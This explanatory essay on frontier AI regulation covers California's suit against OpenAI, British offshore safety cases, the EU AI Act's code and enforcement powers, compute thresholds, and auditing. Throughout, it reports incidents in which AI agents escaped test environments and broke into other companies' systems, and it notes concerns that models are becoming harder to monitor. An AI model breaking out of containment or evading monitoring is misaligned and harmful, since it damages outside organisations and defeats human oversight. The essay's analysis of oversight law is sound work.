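Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The claims are for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, and neither is specific to AI.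 Press reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

The older laws give the state more remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only capped financial penalties. The general law on unfair and fraudulent business practices also covers dangers below SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The company has publicly called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and has promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated testing.

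Eleven months is a short time to judge a statute. The lack of penalties could mean that developers are mostly following their frameworks, that the frameworks are easy to follow, or that the state is still building the capacity to check compliance.

### The "trust but verify" defence

Supporters of these laws can accept much of this criticism and still defend them as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest version of that defence. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act before they understand a fast-moving technology, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first.

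SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts developers, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify what the developers claim, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on the law by strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors changed jobs after doing this work, including one writer who is now at Anthropic, an adviser who is now at OpenAI and another writer who joined the California office that receives incident reports.

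Part of the argument is convincing. The 30-day rule creates a dated public record of every material weakening of a framework, with the company's stated reason. The voluntary commitments produced no such record. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that an important safeguard depended on a phrase that its own author considered ambiguous, and on a capability that nobody could measure directly. A later law could require clearer triggers or fund better tests.

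The evidence has gaps, though. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two frameworks may not be comparable, and a company that searches less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities will have fewer to disclose. The most useful evidence of 2026 came when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not require it to do. That disclosure and the outside investigations that followed showed how little the statute covered, and OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen it. A company that preferred to stay silent could have prevented much of this learning.

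SB 53 also relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. California receives summaries and can go to court, but the law doesn't provide for inspections or independent audits of whether a developer follows its framework.

### Nothing requires the framework to be adequate

The deepest objection is that even thorough verification would only establish whether a developer kept its promise. A California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53 observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, and the enacted text kept that approach. A developer could set its threshold for dangerous capability so high that none of its models would reach it for years, describe the threshold honestly, and comply in full. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, quoted by Nolan, summarised the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of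 your choice", tell the truth about it and don't violate it.

The act comes close to a standard of care only in its opening findings, which say that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But legislative findings explain why a legislature acted and don't create duties, and the act's penalty clause doesn't mention due care.

One reason to leave adequacy out of the law is that nobody has an agreed method for deciding how much protection is enough against a model that can find unknown software flaws. A bad standard might steer every developer towards the same mistake. A duty to meet a standard could also discourage developers from looking for weaknesses and disclosing them, because they could lose permission to operate by admitting one.

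These are good arguments against writing detailed safety measures into a statute, but weaker ones against requiring an official to read a developer's framework and decide whether it is good enough. The British offshore oil industry has worked under a rule of that kind since the 1990s.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers on the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump, and gas escaped and ignited. The government department that inspected platforms was also responsible for promoting oil production, and its inspectors mostly checked compliance with detailed rules. They had visited Piper Alpha weeks earlier without finding the weaknesses that led to the deaths.

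Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 and made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. He proposed moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and requiring each operator to write a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. In 1992, regulations made safety cases a legal requirement, and from November 1995 no existing installation could operate without one that HSE had accepted.

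As in California, the operator writes the document, because it knows the installation best, and must then follow it. The differences lie in what the document has to show and who judges it. An operator must demonstrate that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law this means that the operator must adopt a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. With C for the cost, R for the value of the reduction in risk and k for a factor greater than 1, the safeguard is compulsory unless

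C > k·R

If k is 3, an operator must spend up to three times the expected harm that a safeguard removes, or up to £30 million to remove £10 million of expected harm. The test applies to each additional safeguard, so a platform is not allowed to be more dangerous because it is very profitable. The FRONTIER Act's proposed standard would instead compare a model's total benefits with its total risk.

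The safety case regime differs most from the American laws in its rule on changes. Suppose an operator wants to raise the gas concentration at which a platform shuts down automatically. If this is a material change to the safety case, the operator must send the revision to HSE, and it takes effect only if HSE accepts it. The AI developer in the earlier example needed only to publish and explain its amendment.

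### Did safety cases work?

There has been no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in British waters since. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because such disasters were already rare. The industry began producing gas in British waters in 1967 and had one disaster of that size in the following 21 years. If the true rate had stayed at one every 21 years, the chance of none in the 31 years from 1995 to 2026 would be e^(−31/21), or about 23 percent, so luck alone could plausibly explain the record.

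Smaller accidents are more common and so more informative. Reported leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to explosions, fell considerably in the two decades after the regime began. But a 1989 regulation had already required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, the regulator was new, and production later declined, all of which could also have reduced leaks. The regime probably helped, but no comparable group of British platforms remained under the old rules, so the size of its effect is unknown.

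Critics of safety cases mostly doubt that a convincing document means a safe installation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007 and found serious shortcomings in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, even though it had accepted the operators' safety cases. In military aviation, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

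Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that a team trying to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. She also found little empirical evidence that safety case regimes outperform the alternatives. Her first criticism applies at least as strongly to a developer's own framework, because the developer has commercial reasons to believe in it and no official has to approve it.

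Frontier AI would be harder to regulate than offshore installations in some ways. Offshore engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a valve fails, but there are no comparable records of how often a capable model evades its monitoring. An official deciding whether to accept a framework would rely heavily on judgement, and on tests that the developers themselves consider incomplete. But the workload would be small, because only a handful of companies would need to submit frameworks, whereas HSE had to assess safety cases for a couple of hundred installations. American frameworks are also public, unlike most British offshore safety cases, so outside experts could point out weaknesses that an official had missed.

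A state could adopt part of the British model by requiring a regulator's consent only for changes that weaken a safeguard. Developers could still strengthen their frameworks at once, and the regulator would not have to judge every framework from scratch. This rule would have stopped the company in the example from moving its test to level 4 two days before a release. But a developer that needs permission to weaken its safeguards has a reason to promise less at the start. A regulator would then have to judge the first version too, which the three states have so far avoided.

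## Laws that rely on codes and technical standards

A legislature that wants more than a company's own promises, but does not know which safeguards to require, can write its law in two layers. The statute sets a general duty, such as controlling serious risks. A separate document, usually called a code or a technical standard, explains how to meet that duty, and experts can revise it without waiting for the legislature. Every developer then works from the same detailed text, which no single company wrote, whereas the three American states leave the detail to each developer.

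How quickly a revised code or standard takes legal effect depends on how the statute refers to it. Some laws make a particular edition compulsory, so a new edition binds nobody until an official adopts it. Others leave the code or standard optional and treat following it as a way to show compliance. American boiler law mostly took the first approach, and the EU took the second for AI.

### The boiler code

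On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. By the usual historical count, about 1,900 boiler explosions killed more than 1,200 Americans between 1898 and 1903.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board to write the detailed rules, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced having to build a different boiler for each state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, appointed a committee to write a single code. Its members came from boiler making, steel, insurance and universities. The first edition is dated 1914 and came out in 1915.

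The code turned "safe" into something an inspector could calculate. Its basic rule for the highest pressure at which a boiler may work was

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of solid plate, R the boiler's inside radius, and F a safety factor of at least 5 for new boilers. A boiler with a radius of 36 inches, half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam 80 percent as strong as the plate should burst at about 611 pounds per square inch. With a safety factor of 5, the code allows a pressure of 122 pounds per square inch.

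The engineers could not force anyone to use this formula, but states could, and one after another they adopted the code into law. In 1919 their chief inspectors formed a National Board to make enforcement uniform. Manufacturers could then sell the same boiler design in many states, which gave the industry a commercial reason to support the rules.

Deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels fell from about 200 a year around 1900 to the roughly 13 a year that the National Board recorded in the decade to 2001. Allowing for population growth, the average American's risk fell by a factor of about 50. The code was not the only cause. Steel improved, welding replaced rivets, automatic controls became common, and many factories closed their own boilers when they switched to electricity. British explosions also declined in the late nineteenth century, when Britain had private inspection associations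 and official inquiries but no statutory construction code. Regular inspection may therefore have mattered as much as the engineers' formula.

One encouraging part of this precedent is that the code survived a century of technical change because engineers kept revising it. But they understood the main way the machine they were regulating could fail, and nobody has a comparable formula for an AI model.

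### How the EU's rules fit together

The AI Act's legal test for "systemic risk" is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

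A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools.

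Once a model is in this class, Article 55 gives its developer four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties specifies how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. The ten commitments in its safety and security chapter require signatories to write a safety framework and examine at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define in advance the levels of risk they will accept and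 send the AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market.

Developers still choose those levels themselves, so the code resembles the American laws more than its length suggests. The difference is that a statutory duty backs the code. In the earlier example, a developer moved its requirement for outside testing from capability level 3 to level 4 two days before a release. Under the EU code, it would have to send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days and explain the change. As in California, it would not need permission. But the AI Office could conclude that the weaker framework no longer mitigates the risk, as Article 55 requires, and order further measures, whereas in California the company's new rule would stand.

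### Signing, or finding another way

Providers covered by Article 55 must meet its duties whether or not they sign the optional code. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a "harmonised standard". Following that standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission has promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office was also to give signatories particular help in the first year.

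A developer that does not sign the code has to show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such developers compare their methods with the code and explain any gaps, and it warns that they may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory can therefore reject the code's methods, but it will probably still have to explain its own by comparison with them.

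This has been enough to persuade most developers to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. When the code opened for signature, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

An optional code can also come to be treated as binding. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying who must carry it out, and the code adds an expectation of independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Yet in November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission keeps interpreting the Act in light of the code,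 a company that has not signed the code may find it hard to defend purely internal testing.

### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. (The EU's Omnibus law postponed other parts of the Act that cover high-risk AI systems.) During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It still regards them as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

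When dialogue with a developer is not enough, the Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

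Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing information or access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts it at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* applies the full 3 percent. The text of Article 101 supports Mondaq, since it lists these refusals under the same cap as other breaches. The difference matters because a developer with something serious to hide might choose to pay the smaller fine.

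For the company in the earlier example, with $47 billion in annual revenue, the full European fine of 3 percent would be $1.41 billion. That equals 11 days of revenue, compared with 11 minutes for California's maximum penalty. If skipping a safeguard raised the company's revenue by 0.1 percent, the expected fine would exceed that gain as long as the chance of paying the full amount was above one in 30.

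The Commission's ability to detect violations depends on its access to models, and its procedural rules make that access unusually deep. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to request access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators can have all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which reduces the risk that the developer will tailor the model's behaviour to the test.

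Where there is a risk of serious harm, the same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

These powers are much stronger than those any American state has over frontier models, but the office that exercises them is small. In June 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its powers or designate the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific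 Panel of Independent Experts*.

### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins at other organisations before making the incidents public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies did so at the end of July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

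The EU sent the first formal requests for information in August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date must be wrong for at least some of them.

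The Commission did not at first name the recipients of the safety requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Relying on that report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

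On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The questions also covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

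By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg dates the outreach about the break-ins to October, while Virkkunen dates the specific questions to November. No fine or market restriction under these rules has become public.

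Formal proceedings would have to settle the difficult question of whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

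Both readings have some support. The exclusion is broad, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and breaking into a working company's systems happens in real world conditions. But this exception seems to have been written for tests that a developer deliberately runs in the outside world. Bloomberg's sources describe another route, treating the break-ins as evidence that the developer had assessed its risks badly. That argument looks stronger for a model already on sale in the EU, since the exclusion protects testing before release. If the companies contest the point, EU judges may have to decide it, and their decision will matter more than the size of the first fine.

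### Who writes the code?

The people who understand a technology best often work for the companies that sell it. Their knowledge helps them write a workable code, but they could also use it to write one that suits their employers.

The boiler code itself is the classic example. In 1971 an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the dominant American maker of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. A smaller rival, Hydrolevel, had started to sell a version with a time delay. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a question to ASME about such devices, and the chairman then prepared the answer, which suggested that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the answer to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under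 competition law. A sound engineering code had been used against a competitor, and it took more than a decade of complaints and litigation to correct this.

The EU tried to reduce this danger by putting independent experts, mostly academics, in charge of drafting. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts, and the Commission and the member states then assessed whether the final text was adequate. Campaign groups still complained that the large developers had privileged access to the drafters. It is hard to tell how much the developers' comments weakened the code, because some changes between drafts made it less demanding and others only made it easier to apply.

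Even an independently written code will achieve little if the developer supplies all the evidence that it followed the code. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

A code's flexibility is also a risk to consolidation. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate revisions, in particular as standards emerge. Revisions should help the code keep up with the technology, but they could also weaken it without a parliamentary vote. Developers would still have the general duties in Article 55, but a weaker code would make those duties easier to satisfy.

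### When compute stops tracking danger

Legislators usually regulate a danger through something easier to measure that tends to accompany it, such as speed in the case of dangerous driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when such a proxy stops working. It defines "governance misspecification" as a rule's unsuccessful reliance on proxy terms or metrics. The term comes from AI research, where a system is "misspecified" if it pursues a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted. A misspecified rule may cover too much, too little or both.

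One of its historical cases is very close to AI. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers that other countries might use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations a second (MTOPS). The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1991. Commercial computers kept getting faster, so the government had to keep raising it:

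| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose about 436-fold in nine years, doubling roughly once a year. By the late 1990s, however, buyers could link ordinary computers, each below the limit, into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine no longer had much to do with what a foreign weapons laboratory could calculate. The MTOPS rule nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

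A threshold based on training compute can also fail in both directions. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including ones that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which is close to published estimates for language models, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOPs would take only 10^25 after about 27 months. That is at the edge of the European threshold and far below the American one.

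Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, object more broadly that small models can cause harm when people use them in sensitive settings. This is true, but the objection is weaker against laws about catastrophic risk. Those laws mostly target dangers that appear first in the most capable models, so compute is still a useful first filter for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends treating the threshold as a means rather than an end, and having a mechanism to update it.

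The misspecification article suggests four responses to the wider problem, which current AI laws use to very different degrees. The simplest is to regulate the purpose directly instead of a proxy. The EU partly does this, since its legal test is capability and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. American state laws make compute part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs falls outside them, however dangerous it turns out to be.

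Lawmakers can also state a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts use that purpose to interpret unclear terms. This would help with a vague word like "material" but not with a number, because a court cannot read 10^26 as 10^25.

Regular reviews are another option. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them. According to the article, however, agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

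The last reply is to make updating fast. The Commission must change the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a rule made under powers from the statute, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. It could adjust the number or add further thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). American agencies can also act quickly. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a ban on the redesigned chips, which took effect in less than a week. But the ban came a year after the original restrictions, and Nvidia had been selling the redesigned chips in the meantime.

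Updating the compute threshold would not have helped with the break-ins of 2026, where a different proxy may have failed. The AI Act excludes most testing, so it uses a model's arrival on the market as a proxy for when the model can start to harm outsiders. That was reasonable when models mostly answered questions, but it works poorly for agents that can break out of a test and attack another company. The Commission cannot correct this by delegated act. If the EU courts accept the companies' reading of the exclusion, only a change to the statute will close the gap.

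## Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection

A regulator can act on a breach of a safety rule only if it learns of the breach. The developer holds most of the evidence, in test results, access logs and staff messages. Legislators can expose this evidence by requiring outside audits, making developers report their own accidents, or protecting employees who disclose problems.

### The Illinois audit

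From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer under the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that grows into this category later has 90 days to comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the duty as the first of its kind in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. New York's original RAISE Act may have included a similar rule. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit among its requirements, but the amended text contains none.

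The Illinois statute requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

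The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviation and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit mostly does not cover them.

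Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before more than 100 employees use the model. The auditor could compare the dates of these tests with the company's access logs. If 400 employees had used one model for three weeks before its test, the auditor would have to report this, and the Attorney General could cite the report in a lawsuit. The same conduct would pass the audit if the framework did not require outside testing.

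The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can, however, insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. National Law Review says that officials receive the full report, but the statute gives them a redacted one even when they ask for access. (Another clause keeps any unredacted copy in the state's possession out of public records, so the drafters apparently thought officials might sometimes obtain one.)

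Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties as violating a framework. An audit with critical findings carries no penalty in itself, but it may reveal violations that do.

### Verifiers, certificates and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, each very large developer would choose its own verifier and give it access to its records and operations. Every six months the verifier would send its assessment to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad result. Developers in the bill's lower "large" tier would need only an auditor to certify that they follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois.

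King expects competition to improve the verifiers, an idea he traces to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. He argues that no developer wants to hire a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that wants quick approval may also avoid one known for finding problems. The government's power to revoke a verifier's licence is a more convincing safeguard, provided officials examine the verifiers' work closely enough to notice when it is poor. King also points out a gap in coverage. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion on development but earned no revenue would not count as very large, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue.

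SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in California's 2025–26 legislative session, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in the same session, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Neither bill required developers to hire an auditor, but enrolment would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which has no register of auditors and no procedure for removing a bad one.

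An annual audit also comes too late to stop a problem during training. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that, on 20 September, an agent left its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. An auditor might read about such an event a year later, whereas an evaluator working inside the company could ask that day why nobody had stopped the run.

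Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company while it develops its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host them, but the pledges are voluntary, so either company could withdraw an evaluator's access after a disagreement, when access matters most. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right of entry, a minimum term and permission to report to a regulator without the company's consent.

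On 4 September the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on developers to negotiate a voluntary agreement on the pace of development, with third-party verification. They said they do not regard it as a replacement for government action but expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

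### When the audited company chooses its auditor

Corporate accounting shows what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Any Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts put both payments at risk. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud in June 2002.

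When Enron collapsed, the large accounting firms inspected each other's work. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, and given it a clean report, which became public in January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. Firms that expected to be reviewed in turn had little reason to be harsh.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work (every year for the largest firms) and can punish them. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate off a client after five years, and moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the act left the basic conflict of interest in place, under public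 inspection.

The inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, which created a comparison group among foreign companies listed in the United States. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But the board has not made audits reliable. Its inspectors found that about 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors select riskier ones.

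Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the payment problem more directly in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. They worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

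Illinois has limited protection against this problem. Its ban on financial interests might cover a large consulting contract, though not explicitly, and the state has no rule on auditor rotation. Above all, no official inspects the auditors. Illinois could adopt the Gujarat design cheaply by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from the fees it will already collect from large developers. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the PCAOB model because of its licences, but the developer would still choose the verifier.

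### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Inspection by rivals worked better in the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The electricity companies that ran the country's reactors realised that an accident at any plant could shut down every reactor, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, spend weeks at a plant roughly every two years and then grade it. The grades are confidential, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare.

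INPO cannot fine its members, but others can put pressure on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can shut down a reactor, and the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. For example, the regulator closed Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In early 1988, with the reactors still shut, INPO wrote to the owner's directors that the problem was the company's management, and senior executives soon left.

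Safety improved in INPO's first two decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from around seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO may not have caused all of this improvement, because the regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained financially from keeping their reactors running. INPO and government inspections both missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

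AI companies have a similar reason to check each other, since one disaster could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But the electricity companies of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they could show each other their operating methods without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer could learn valuable secrets. A neutral body might inspect them instead, though it would lack some of the practical knowledge that made INPO's teams credible. The industry's Frontier Model Forum could play INPO's coordinating role, but no regulator or insurer with comparable power over its members backs it yet.

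### The shortage of auditors

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. The work needs experts in machine learning, security and auditing, and most of those who know how the largest models behave work for the companies that make them. Some who have left still own shares in their former employers. Illinois seems to let them take part in audits, because it requires the report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest but does not ban such conflicts. A stricter rule would exclude some of the best candidates.

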